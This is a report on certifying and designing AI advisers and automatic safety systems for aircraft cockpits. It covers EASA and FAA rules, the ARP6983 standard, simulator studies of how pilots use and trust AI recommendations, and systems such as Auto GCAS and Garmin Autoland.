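EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They cover Levels 1 and 2 and respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. The consultation ran for four months, until 10 March 2026, according to EASA's list of consultations, although AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation. In September, Ryan reported that EASA had yet to publish its responses, so the proposed text may still change.

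120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a website about drone regulation, describes how the proposal works. Developers would grade each hazard from H1 (involving deaths) to H5 (no safety effect) and estimate its likelihood. Together, the grade and likelihood would determine the assurance level. For systems that work with people, developers would also have to provide ways of managing errors and explanations suited to the operation.

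The proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service. It also excludes hybrid AI, which combines different techniques, when the effect on safety is high. EASA's 2024 concept paper classes generative AI built on large language models as hybrid. A language model that advised a crew on engine shutdowns would therefore probably fall outside these first rules for two reasons.

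A second proposal is meant to adapt the general framework to particular fields, including airworthiness and flight operations. Until then, the framework will not specify exactly what an aircraft manufacturer must show for a cockpit adviser. EASA planned the proposal for 2026. It was not among the first 50 entries on the agency's consultation list in July, and Ryan still described it as a future step in September. EASA's terms of reference for the work also include the rules for aircrew, so it could eventually affect how pilots train with such systems.

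EASA publishes its concept papers before the formal rules, and they are not binding. They describe what the agency is likely to expect from developers, and EASA can refer to them when it approves a particular product. Issue 02, from March 2024, covered machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. The agency released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The new issue adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge (EASA, 2026). It was still a draft when the comment period ended, and a consolidation phase was due to follow.

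### The industry standard and the American approach

Rules of this kind usually state what a manufacturer must achieve, and industry standards supply an accepted method. The planned standard for machine learning is *ARP6983 / ED-324*, which the US-based SAE International and Europe's EUROCAE began developing in 2019. A first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. The two organisations then aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

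In its August 2025 draft, the first issue of the standard covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service, and only functions up to development assurance level C. A manufacturer must first assess the hazards in the usual way, and cannot use the standard if the result is level A or B. The committee describes this as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology.

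The cap leaves a gap between the two European texts. According to 120magl, EASA's proposal excludes systems that could cause a catastrophe but not every system with hazardous failures. A fixed, non-hybrid model with hazardous failures could therefore fall under the rules but have no industry standard for showing compliance. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning and other techniques in a later issue. A supporting report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

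The United States takes a less centralised approach. The FAA applies its existing safety rules to each project, whatever technology the applicant uses, and relies heavily on industry standards for the method of showing compliance. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that learn while in use, and favours starting with low-risk applications. This gives manufacturers more flexibility but leaves them less certain at the outset about what evidence the regulator will accept.

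The two regulators consult each other. The FAA and Boeing belonged to the group that helped draft EASA's proposal, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. In June 2026, the FAA and EASA said their leaders would regularly review routes to certification and flight deck automation, according to Ryan's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026).

Regulators can also approve a novel product before general rules exist by writing a special condition for it. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* explains that EASA did this for machine learning because the existing specifications for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover whether people could understand the system's output.

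### Testing the crew as well as the software

Human-factors rules for airliners already require equipment that the crew uses to behave predictably and unambiguously, and to let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. Learned systems make the first requirement harder to meet. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* argues that no amount of theoretical training would let pilots follow the calculations behind an AI's advice, so existing design methods may not be enough. It proposes requirements in eight areas, from system design to the readiness of the organisation that will use the system.

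The first issue of the joint industry standard does not cover human factors, and a separate EUROCAE report on them was still a draft in late 2026. A manufacturer could therefore follow the standard and still know little about what crews will do with the system. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations.

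If a safety case assumes that pilots will catch bad advice, that assumption can be tested. Suppose a manufacturer wants to claim that crews reject at least 99% of bad advice. To show this with 95% confidence, it would need to give about 300 crews one piece of wrong advice each and have none of them follow it. A claim of 90% would require 29 crews. By comparison, the Stanford and Air Force trial, one of the larger ones with an AI adviser, had 24 pilots. The test would also need to reproduce the alerts, noise and workload of the full emergency.

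EASA applies a related principle to AI tools that approved organisations use for their own work. A tool may need no qualification of its own if people fully and independently verify its output, but it does need qualification if they rely on that output. The same test makes sense for a cockpit adviser, and the accident record suggests that a hurried crew will usually rely on the adviser's output without fully verifying it.

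### Whether to keep machine learning out of critical alerts

Sceptics of learned warning systems have a strong case. No feasible test can show directly that such a system fails less than once in a billion hours, and its inner workings lack the traceability that would let engineers rely on less testing. Fire and stall warnings already work by rules that people can inspect. A learned system that hid "unimportant" alerts would add another danger, because a mistake could remove the evidence that would have revealed it.

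Supporters can reply that fixed rules have failed in the very emergencies at issue, since no alert pointed to the cause on Air France 447 or the 737 MAX flights. Keeping AI out would leave those gaps. Regulators also don't seem to plan to exclude AI completely. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first approvals to include systems that alert crews to the risk of running off the end of a runway. Such alerts are important, but providing them is a much narrower task than diagnosing a cascade.

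The two positions differ less than they seem to if the AI adds advice and every conventional alert stays in place. The sceptics' strongest arguments concern systems that replace or suppress alerts. But even a system labelled "advisory" can do great harm, because a crew that believes its wrong diagnosis may stop reading the correct messages beside it.

A manufacturer should therefore grade the severity of the adviser's errors as if the crew will follow the wrong advice, unless trials with deliberately wrong advice have shown that crews won't. Ranking airports for an aircraft with plenty of fuel and working controls might then stay within level C, where the new standard will offer a method, but telling a crew which engine to shut down after one has failed would go beyond that level.

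## What the system should tell the crew, and when it should act itself

If an AI adviser identifies the wrong engine, the pilots may catch the mistake before anyone acts on it, but they can't if the software shuts the engine down by itself. The software's errors matter more as it does more for the crew. A single example, an electrical failure, is enough to compare the options.

### One electrical failure, five kinds of help

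Each engine of a Boeing 737-8 drives a generator that powers its own main electrical network, called a transfer bus. If one generator stops, switches called bus tie breakers normally connect its bus to the other generator. In *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist*, Linskens (2020) built a simulator scenario in which this backup fails. The left generator's drive shaft breaks, the tie breakers do not work, and the auxiliary generator was out of service before take-off, so the left bus loses power.

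Within about four seconds, the crew gets alerts for the failed drive, the lost power source and the dead bus. The autopilot disconnects and a horn sounds. More alerts follow for the yaw damper (which steadies the aircraft's side-to-side motion), two fuel pumps, an electric hydraulic pump, the heaters for three outside sensors, the anti-skid brakes and the terrain warning system. Overheat lights also come on for two cockpit windows, although the windows have only lost their heating. The failure brings up 12 checklists.

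A warning system could help with this in five ways. The wording in the table is invented.

| Kind of help | What the crew would see |
|---|---|
| Listing the failures | DRIVE 1, SOURCE OFF 1, TRANSFER BUS OFF 1, YAW DAMPER and the rest, in order of arrival |
| Sorting them | The same messages, with the most urgent first |
| Naming the primary fault | "Left generator drive failed. Left bus has no backup." |
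| Recommending an action | "Disconnect left generator drive. Land at nearest suitable airport." |
| Acting | "Switches set for loss of left bus. Left drive still connected." |

With a plain list, the crew only has to trust that each message reflects a real signal and that none is missing. A false message might lead them to run one needless checklist. The bigger drawback is the time the pilots need to find one failure behind a dozen symptoms, especially when some messages, like the overheat lights, are misleading.

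If the system sorts the messages, the crew must also trust the order. The simulator's display had room for 11 messages, and this failure filled more than one page. A message about anti-skid brakes matters little in cruise but a great deal on a short, wet runway, so a crew that never reached the second page could land without knowing that the brakes might lock. The crew can recover from a bad order as long as they can still open every message, but if the software hides the ones it ranks lowest, they have no way to notice its mistake.

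When the system names the primary fault, the crew depends on an inference that appears in no single message. That inference can be correct but incomplete. The broken drive shaft set off this cascade, but the pilot also needs to know that the tie breakers have failed, or they would expect the other generator to take over. A wrong diagnosis does no damage by itself, but it can lead the crew to the wrong checklist and stop them looking for the right one.

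A crew that follows a recommendation trusts that the diagnosis and procedure are correct and that the system has taken account of everything else that matters. Once a crew disconnects a generator drive, they can't reconnect it in flight, because maintenance staff must reset it on the ground. If the system wrongly told this crew to disconnect the right-hand drive and they did, they would lose their last generator and have only the batteries. A guard covers the switch and both pilots must agree before either touches it, which gives them a chance to catch the error.

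If the software operated that switch itself, neither pilot would have the chance. Yet airliners already take many small actions automatically. Working tie breakers restore power to the dead bus before a pilot could find the switch. The crew then trusts that the action was right, that the software will stop when it should, and that the display will show what the software did.

The crew must trust the system more at each step from listing information to acting itself, but the harm from a mistake depends largely on whether they can undo it. Software that turns off a pump, which a pilot can turn on again, may risk less than a recommendation to disconnect a generator drive, which the crew cannot reconnect in flight. The diagnostic tools that the NTSB called for after the 737 MAX accidents could only name the fault or also recommend an action.

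### Four displays and 128 approaches

*Pilot Performance During Multiple Failures* (Singer and Dekker, 2000) compared several of these options. Eight pilots flew 128 simulated approaches with multiple failures, using four warning displays. One display listed everything that had failed. Another guided the pilots through their response. A third dealt with the failures itself and showed the pilots what still worked. The fourth neither guided the pilots nor dealt with the failures.

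Pilots were slowest and made the most errors with the display that listed everything. They made no errors with the display that guided them or with the one that dealt with the failures and showed what still worked.

In the electrical failure, a display of what still works would show the crew that the second autopilot is available and that the right bus has power. With a list of failures, pilots have to work this out from memory by ruling out what has failed, while flying an approach.

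Pilots had said they disliked this kind of guidance, but they performed better with it. Designers therefore cannot choose a display by asking pilots which they prefer. The same caution applies to the trials in which pilots liked a language model's advice but researchers did not measure whether it helped.

Singer and Dekker warned against concluding that designers should simply automate more. One reason for caution is that the experiment was small. If the pilots used each display equally often, each display had 32 approaches, and 32 approaches without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%. A display can reliably guide a crew through failures its designers have already solved, but the experiment gives no reason to expect the same success when the diagnosis is wrong.

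### A checklist that carries out its own steps

Linskens tested a limited form of automatic action in the electrical failure. Of the twelve airline pilots with usable results, six used a copy of the Boeing 787's electronic checklist, and six used a version that could carry out many of the steps itself when the pilot pressed a button. The automated version followed fixed rules, with no machine learning, and the pilot could stop it at any time.

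The software never operated a guarded or irreversible switch, or one that both pilots must agree to use. In the electrical failure, it still cut the pilot's steps by 54%.

The median time pilots spent on the checklists fell from 729 seconds to 501, and the median time they took to decide where to land fell from 475 seconds to 233. Their ratings of workload and situation awareness did not change significantly. Each group had six pilots, and the time savings were statistically significant only in a one-sided test. Each pilot also worked alone, with no aircraft to fly.

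Every pilot who used the automated version wanted more feedback from it. They trusted it enough to start it, but afterwards they often looked up at the overhead panel to see which switches it had moved. This took up some of the time the automation had saved. A short report of the final switch positions could have made the check unnecessary.

The pilots decided faster, but both groups overlooked a possible restriction on the approach. The checklist required landing at the nearest suitable airport, which offered only an area-navigation approach. This type of approach depends on the aircraft's navigation computers, and some of the pilots' airlines do not permit it after this bus fails. Nine of the twelve pilots chose that airport. None of the twelve, including those whose airlines forbid the approach, considered whether it was still allowed.

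Automating the checklist steps could not help with this, because the checklist did not contain the missing fact. An AI adviser could compare the failed systems with the equipment each approach requires and supply that fact in one line, like the brief alerts LISA gave at Telluride.

### Recommending an airport

The most careful comparison of AI recommendations with less directive help also looks at choosing where to land. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) asked 32 professional airline pilots to make diversion decisions in a desktop A320 simulator. Each pilot flew alone and used one of four versions of a tablet assistant, with eight pilots per version.

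All four versions showed a map and a table of nearby airports with their runways, weather, distance and the fuel that would remain on arrival. The basic version added nothing else. The recommendation version appeared only in an emergency, ranked the airports and marked no more than three as the best.

The third version, called continuous support, was available throughout the flight and highlighted possible problems at each airport, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red. In an emergency, it adjusted the highlights to the situation, so it might highlight a crosswind after an engine failure but not in normal flight. It never recommended an airport. The fourth version combined continuous support in normal flight with recommendations in an emergency.

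Every pilot faced the same three situations. First, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, and the assistant recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, a sound choice. Then a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic on a flight from Tenerife to Munich, and the assistant recommended Casablanca, the closest airport. Finally, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing, and the assistant recommended Hanover.

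Hanover looked like a good choice but could be congested, because it is the usual alternative to Hamburg and every other flight bound for Hamburg might go there too. The assistant took no account of traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it considered only what appeared in the table. Four other pilots who discussed the scenario before the experiment raised the traffic problem without prompting.

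| Version | Chose Hanover | Average time saved in the engine failure, compared with the basic version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic table | 1 of 8 | Not applicable |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Only the recommendation group chose Hanover significantly more often than the pilots with the basic table. Two pilots in that group did think of the traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside and looked for their own options.

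Recommendations did not clearly speed up decisions compared with continuous support. In the engine failure, pilots decided faster with all three AI versions than with the basic table, though the evidence for recommendations alone was statistically weak. In the medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of help decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those with recommendations alone, but the evidence for this difference was also weak. Many of the pilots with both had already picked Casablanca during normal flight in case of an emergency, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Pilots seeing Casablanca for the first time had to check it. When Hamburg closed, pilots were not in a hurry and took about equally long with each version.

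The recommendations also did not improve pilots' choices in the first two situations. Almost every pilot chose Paris in the first and Casablanca in the second, with or without AI. In this study, good recommendations saved some time, but bad ones misled pilots.

Continuous support also biased pilots. The assistant marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red. The eight pilots with the basic table dismissed the wet runway in a few words or did not mention it, and seven of them went to Berlin. Many pilots who saw the red mark found it hard to ignore, even though they considered the runway perfectly usable. The colours a system uses can therefore influence a crew's decision even when the system recommends nothing.

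The pilots worried about this kind of influence. One described how easily a pilot might give in: "if it says so, then we'll take Hanover." Seventeen found recommendations useful or wanted them added, while eleven rejected them or saw no benefit. Highlights bothered the pilots less, provided the highlights made sense. Thirty of the 32 pilots most valued having the information in one place, which even the basic version gave them.

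One pilot compared the problem to a captain consulting a first officer. A captain who announces a preferred airport and then asks for objections will probably hear none, so the captain should let the other pilot speak first. Some pilots suggested that the assistant should likewise show its recommendation only after they have reached their own. That would preserve a second opinion but slow decisions, as Swaroop and colleagues found when people had to answer before seeing the AI's advice.

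### Why guidance helped in one study and misled in the other

In Singer and Dekker's experiment, pilots made no errors when the warning display gave them guidance. In a diversion task, however, an assistant's recommendations led six of eight pilots to choose Hanover. A warning display deals with the aircraft's own systems, and engineers can often work out the correct response in advance. The choice of airport also depends on traffic, the passengers' needs and the airline's wishes, and the assistant lacked information about some of these.

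Zhang and colleagues also deliberately made one of the recommendations bad. The problem did not appear in their first two scenarios, where the advice was reasonable, so those scenarios alone would have made recommendations look harmless and fairly quick. Any study in which the guidance is always right will favour the version that guides most firmly, because pilots who follow it without thinking do best.

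The two results are therefore compatible. Guidance helps most when the designers know the whole problem, and it misleads when the system lacks an important fact. In the electrical failure, the system could guide the crew through the switches with some confidence. For the choice of airport, the system would do better to show what each airport offers and which factors it has not considered, including traffic, and let the pilots form a view before it ranks the options.

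What the system should tell the crew also depends on how much time they have. A pilot who is an hour from Hamburg loses little by thinking first, but one on approach with several systems failing may only have time for a short instruction.

Both studies have limits as guides to an airline cockpit. The diversion assistant calculated its rankings with a formula that the researchers tuned by hand, so its mistake was easy to explain afterwards, while a learned system's might not be. The pilots who used it also worked alone. A second pilot might have thought of the traffic at Hanover, or might have accepted the same recommendation.

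### Pulling a fighter away from the ground

Advice cannot help a pilot who has passed out. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who lost consciousness in a US Air Force F-16 after a hard turn drained the blood from his brain. The aircraft fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted "recover" over the radio. Less than four seconds before it would have hit the ground, the F-16 rolled upright and climbed by itself.

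The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, had taken over. Like the terrain warning system on an airliner, it compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map. If a crash is imminent, it prompts the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and then returns control.

Its designers gave it three rules in strict order. First, it must do no harm, which rules out manoeuvres that the aircraft or pilot could not withstand. Second, it must not interfere with what pilots do on purpose, such as flying low or in close formation. Preventing collisions comes third, because fighter pilots had tuned out earlier ground-collision warnings after too many nuisance alerts, and they would have been even less willing to accept a system that seized the controls needlessly as often.

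Auto GCAS avoids this by waiting until the last instant to act. An attentive pilot would already have pulled up by then, so not responding is evidence that something is wrong.

In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If the tests resembled real emergencies, this supports 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 560. According to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, the system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into the ground. The laboratory, which helped develop the system, estimates that it can prevent 98% of these deaths. The count of rescues does not show how often the system intervened unnecessarily.

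Auto GCAS is spreading to other aircraft and air forces. The F-35 has had it since 2019. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to its Super Hornet and Growler jets. In December 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* reported that Israel's F-16s would soon receive it.

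An airliner could not copy the design directly. The first 1 g only supports the aircraft's weight, so a 5 g pull-up leaves 4 g to bend the flight path upwards, while a 2 g pull-up, which is closer to what an airliner can safely pull, leaves only 1 g. From the same shallow dive at the same speed, the airliner would need about four times as much height to recover. An automatic system would therefore have to act sooner, when a crash was less certain and the pilots might be about to respond, so it would intervene needlessly more often.

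### Letting the autopilot avoid traffic

Some airliners can act automatically to avoid other aircraft. Airbus developed a function, first certified on the A380 in 2009, that lets the autopilot fly a collision-avoidance command. The autopilot climbs or descends at the required rate while the pilots monitor it.

The function acts only if the autopilot is already on. If a pilot is flying by hand, the display shows how to follow the command and the pilot carries it out. The crew can disconnect the autopilot at any time. The underlying traffic system does not issue commands close to the ground.

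The main argument for the function is the poor record of manual responses in the European radar study. Pilots can start late out of surprise, climb too gently, or reject the command because they have seen a different aircraft. An autopilot avoids these errors, but it also follows unnecessary commands and cannot detect the traffic system's mistakes. Comparing the radar tracks of aircraft with and without the function would show how much it helps in practice.

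Fighters need more information to do this because they manoeuvre hard and fly close together on purpose. In 2017, AFRL completed successful flight tests of a system that prevents both ground and mid-air collisions. AFRL later reported that the system still lacked a secure, fast data link for aircraft to share their positions. Without that link, the software could fly the manoeuvre but could not reliably locate the other aircraft.

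### Landing without the pilot

Emergency autoland flies the aircraft for minutes instead of seconds. Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, received US approval for its Autoland system on a small Piper aircraft in 2020. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start itself if the pilot appears incapacitated. It chooses an airport based on runway, weather, terrain and fuel, announces the emergency by radio, lands and stops on the runway. It does not follow air traffic control's spoken instructions, so controllers have to clear other aircraft out of its way.

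Autoland was first used in an actual emergency in December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system started automatically, broadcast that the pilot was incapacitated and landed the aircraft safely near Denver. But the pilots were conscious. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, they had put on oxygen masks and chose to leave the system on because the situation was complex.

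The pilots had used Autoland to fly the aircraft while they dealt with the pressure failure, which is not its main purpose. The software could not detect this, and air traffic controllers heard a false statement about the crew. One landing is little evidence of reliability, but it suggests that conscious pilots may hand over control in a difficult emergency. Designers should therefore test for that case as well as for incapacitated pilots.

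Autoland suits an emergency in which no pilot is fit to fly but the aircraft still flies normally. After a cascade of failures, the pilots may be fit while the aircraft has lost some of the sensors, controls or brakes that an automatic landing needs.

### Trust moves to the designer

These systems still require trust. A pilot can decide whether to believe a warning, but when a system acts automatically, its designers have made that decision years earlier, for situations they could imagine, and an unconscious pilot cannot overrule them. MCAS acted on data from a single sensor and resumed after the pilots had countered it, which contributed to two fatal crashes.

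Moving the decision from pilots to designers can still be an improvement, because designers have more time. The engineers behind Auto GCAS could test the system 1,670 times, while the student in the F-16 had less than four seconds and was in no state to make a decision. Whether the move is wise depends on how designers use that time. Lyons, Ho and colleagues, in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, found that test pilots' trust depended on the near absence of nuisance interventions, on recoveries that resembled what a pilot would do, and on training that demonstrated the system's reliability. Niedober, Masequesmay and colleagues (2014) link the system's success to close agreement between the engineers and the test pilots. Defence Blog notes that conscious pilots can also override it.

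Pilots may come to depend on such protection in ways its designers did not intend. A pilot who counts on an automatic recovery might fly lower or watch the ground less closely. False satellite signals could then leave that pilot unprotected, or make the system pull the aircraft up unnecessarily.

All three systems handle a more clearly defined problem than a cascade of failures. Software can measure the danger from another aircraft or a hillside, the safe response is almost always a known manoeuvre, and the intervention ends once the danger has passed. Even landing for an incapacitated pilot has a single agreed goal. In the electrical failure, software can safely reset a pump or reconnect a bus when the problem is equally well defined, provided that it reports what it did and the crew can reverse it. Disconnecting a generator drive requires a diagnosis that may be wrong, and the crew cannot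 reverse it before landing, so only the two pilots should control that switch.

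## Explanations, everyday use and trust formed before the emergency

If an AI adviser tells pilots to disconnect a generator drive, which they cannot reconnect in flight, they need a reason to trust the advice. They might get that reason during the emergency, from what the adviser shows them about the diagnosis, or beforehand, from the adviser's test results, their training and earlier flights.

Some designers want the crew to judge each piece of advice as it comes, using the reasons and confidence level the system displays to decide how much to trust it. Others hold that the system must be dependable before the flight begins, because a crew that stops to judge the advice loses the time the advice was meant to save.

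### Case by case, or settled beforehand

The argument for judging each case is that an adviser may be much less accurate in multiple failures than its overall record suggests. The crew might be able to tell this from the adviser's confidence level. Suppose that in multiple failures the adviser reports high confidence half the time and is right in 85% of those cases, and reports low confidence the other half and is right in 35%. (These figures and those in the later calculations are invented.) A crew that would be right half the time unaided would be right in 60% of cases if it always followed the adviser, and in 67.5% if it followed the adviser only when confidence was high and relied on its own judgment otherwise.

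The gain depends on accurate confidence levels. If the adviser is right 60% of the time whatever confidence it reports, a crew that follows only the confident advice is right 55% of the time, less than if it followed all the advice. Zhang and colleagues, reviewing earlier research for their study of diversions, found that displaying confidence had repeatedly helped people rely on AI more appropriately, but that models can report high confidence when they are wrong. Explanations did worse, often leading people, including experts in the task, to trust the AI blindly.

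The main argument for settling trust before an emergency is that it saves time. If a crew needs 60 seconds to decide unaided and 10 seconds to read the advice, the advice can save 50 seconds. If the crew also spends 40 seconds deciding whether to believe the advice, it saves only 10. One pilot in the diversion study predicted that colleagues would question the computer, want to decide for themselves and try to use everything at once, and "then you'll probably need ages".

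In their joint position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European and international pilots' associations (ECA and IFALPA) call for AI systems to present options, show how they selected them and give a confidence level for each. The associations also say that trust should come from "transparency and thorough certification, understanding and training", and they object to any attempt to promote trust in AI as a branding exercise.

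### Three pilots and two mock-ups

Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, interviewed three pilots, who firmly preferred to establish trust before an emergency. Two flew for German airlines. The third had been a fighter pilot and regularly test-flew passenger aircraft. The three pilots averaged 6,833 flying hours.

In video calls of about two hours, each pilot first described a difficult diversion, then watched the researchers demonstrate two mock-ups of a digital assistant. In the demonstration, a passenger had a heart attack and the crew needed an airport. One mock-up listed the surrounding airports and flagged possible problems at each. With the other, the pilot set criteria, and the assistant ranked the airports and used colours to show how likely each was to meet them.

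The researchers asked what the pilots would do if the airport that looked best lay in a no-fly zone that the assistant did not account for. One replied that a system he had to worry about would be no use to him, because "it occupies me more than taking the decision myself". Another said that a system with so much influence on a decision had to recognise such things reliably. Storath and colleagues concluded that pilots demand guaranteed trustworthiness and refuse to calibrate their trust during an emergency.

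No manufacturer could give that guarantee, and the pilots' other remarks were less absolute. The two airline pilots said they never trust anything blindly and always check whether it is valid. The two positions are compatible if the pilots are checking facts. A pilot can quickly confirm that a runway is open, but working out whether software has weighed a dozen factors properly takes much longer.

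The pilots' views on explanation fit this reading. All three wanted to know where the AI got its information, and none was interested in its inner workings. One asked for each hint to link to its source document, preferably one that pilots already use, such as the flight's briefing package. Two found a short summary of an airport's problems more transparent than the coloured ranking, although the ranking showed more about how the assistant reached its answer. The third thought he would notice mistakes more easily with the ranking, because he would have chosen the criteria himself.

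The airline pilots also doubted that anyone would rely on a tool made only for emergencies. One, who had diverted four or five times in twelve years, said he would need to use the system in everyday situations before he would use it in abnormal ones.

These opinions come from three people who watched a demonstration and never used the assistant. The researchers described their analysis as loose and planned to recruit at least three more airline pilots. Singer and Dekker found that pilots' opinions can be a poor guide to what helps them.

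### What 32 pilots wanted to know

The later diversion study, by some of the same researchers, tested working versions of the assistant with 32 airline pilots and supports the point about information. Seventeen pilots asked exactly what the assistant's figures covered. They wanted to know whether the flight time included the approach, whether the fuel figure included the final reserve, and whether the stopping margin allowed for a technical failure. Only three asked why the assistant had recommended a particular airport, and four asked how it weighted its criteria.

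In an emergency, the pilot's most important question could be the one about the stopping margin. If the calculation assumes fully working brakes, it will mislead a crew that has just lost a hydraulic system, however well the assistant explains its ranking.

Pilots who received recommendations could also edit the criteria behind them, and a few did so to question the assistant's choice. Some were surprised that it had not recommended their favourite airport, so they relaxed or removed criteria until it did, then took the result as confirmation. That result was weak evidence, because they had changed the criteria to produce it. Another pilot tried the same thing but could not get his airport recommended, which made him think further about his choice. Editing criteria therefore helped most when the assistant still did not recommend the pilot's favourite airport.

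### More explanation, much the same trust

*User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024) tested whether more explanation raises trust in a prototype from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The system warns of trouble along the route or at the destination and lists other airports nearby.

Eighteen Airbus pilots each flew two scenarios in an A320 cockpit simulator. In one, a flight from Dublin to Munich, the crosswind at Munich rose above the airline's limit. In the other, a flight from Madrid, snow was likely to close both of Munich's runways. Ternus divided the pilots into two groups of nine, matched as far as possible by age and attitude to AI. Both groups saw the same warnings, but one group could also open a page with the data source and confidence level for each warning, and a second page with details of each airport.

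In each pair of figures in the table, the first is from the first flight and the second from the second flight.

| Average rating | With explanations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system, general scale (1 to 5) | 3.37, 3.43 | 3.24, 3.26 |
| Trust in the system, aviation scale (midpoint 3) | 4.50, 4.67 | 4.04, 4.37 |
| "Enough information to trust it adequately" | 3.11, 3.78 | 2.67, 2.67 |

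Only the last difference, on the second flight, was statistically significant. Ternus compared the groups on many questions, so one such result could be due to chance. With nine pilots in each group, the study could detect only very large effects. Reliably detecting a difference as small as the one on the general scale would take nearly 200 pilots in each group, so the nonsignificant results do not show that explanations leave trust unchanged.

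Several pilots forgot that they could open the extra page of explanation. Two of them began using it only on the second flight, after a reminder, and then changed their rating of whether they had enough information. This happened in calm flight with no failures. A crew in an emergency is even less likely to open such a page, so anything they need to judge the advice should already be on the screen.

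In interviews, every pilot in the group with explanations valued the data source. Four in the other group had asked for something like it while flying. The confidence level was less popular because pilots did not know how to interpret it. Several said they would need long experience to tell whether it matched reality.

In *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance*, Ternus (2026) compares two versions of an assistance system and argues that transparency does not necessarily raise trust but helps pilots assess whether their trust is appropriate. Ternus measured trust only through pilots' own reports and did not test whether they would catch a wrong warning, so a high rating could reflect either good judgment or too much faith. The display also had no AI behind it, and Ternus wrote its messages in advance with the help of experts. To confirm the claim about transparency,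 researchers would have to include some wrong warnings and see whether the better-informed pilots rejected more of them.

DLR (2025) asked the 21 pilots in the AIR-DA trials how much they need to know about an AI to trust it sufficiently. It was still evaluating the answers in November 2025.

### When watching the assistant becomes a job

Transparency can also take attention away from flying. In *Principles for ‘intelligent assistant’ systems in future flight deck design*, Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026) gave four pilots an assistant that carried out a checklist by itself. In the simulated scenario, the second pilot had become incapacitated, so each pilot was alone in an Airbus A330 in cruise when the oil in one engine overheated.

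The assistant displayed each step and counted down for 5 to 10 seconds before taking it, so the pilot could check or stop it. In different scenarios, it also announced its actions aloud or moved the throttle lever where the pilot could see and feel it. Some scenarios began with the pilot away from the controls, so the pilot had to work out what the assistant had already done.

The pilots had plenty of information but struggled to use it while flying. One complained, "Now I can't be PF because I'm reading the ECAM", meaning he could not act as the pilot flying. Others expected the spoken commentary to drown out air traffic control. One worried that the assistant would move the wrong engine's switch, with no second pilot to confirm the choice. The assistant also began shutting down the engine before the pilot had increased thrust on the other, so the aircraft drifted from its assigned altitude.

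All four found the countdowns too short, although pilots had suggested the timings while the researchers were designing the system. The four wanted the assistant to wait for a pilot to start it, or to leave much more time between steps. They also preferred a simple chime to a spoken account of every action.

Saunders and colleagues interviewed the pilots after the scenarios but did not measure trust or performance, so they identified a drawback of transparency without showing how large it is.

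| Study | Pilots | What they did | Evidence on trust | Performance measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storath and colleagues | 3 | Watched demonstrations of two mock-ups | Interviews | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | 32 | Chose airports in three simulated diversions | Interviews, and whether they followed poor advice | Choice and decision time |
| Ternus | 18 | Flew two scenarios without an emergency | Questionnaires and interviews | No |
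| Saunders and colleagues | 4 | Supervised an automatic engine checklist | Interviews | No |

None of the four tested whether an explanation helps pilots catch wrong advice about a failing aircraft.

### What a pilot can use in seconds

Some alerts need almost no explanation. On approach, an aircraft must reach the right speed, rate of descent and flap setting by a certain point, or the crew should abandon the landing and go around. Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025), in *Human-machine collaboration in destabilized approaches*, tested software that predicts before that point whether an approach will fail these criteria, then shows a short caution on the main flight display. In 24 simulated approaches flown by airline pilots, the results suggested that the software improved safety, especially by getting crews to go around when they should. It was less successful at helping pilots rescue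 approaches that were too fast.

Pilots already know what an unstable approach is and what to do about one, and the speed is on the same display as the caution. A diagnosis of a hidden fault needs a little more support. For a twin-engine turboprop, the adviser might display:

*Engine 2 has lost power. High confidence. Based on propeller speed and fuel flow. Wrong if engine 2 torque is normal.*

At about four words a second, a pilot can read this in roughly five seconds. A 200-word explanation would take 50.

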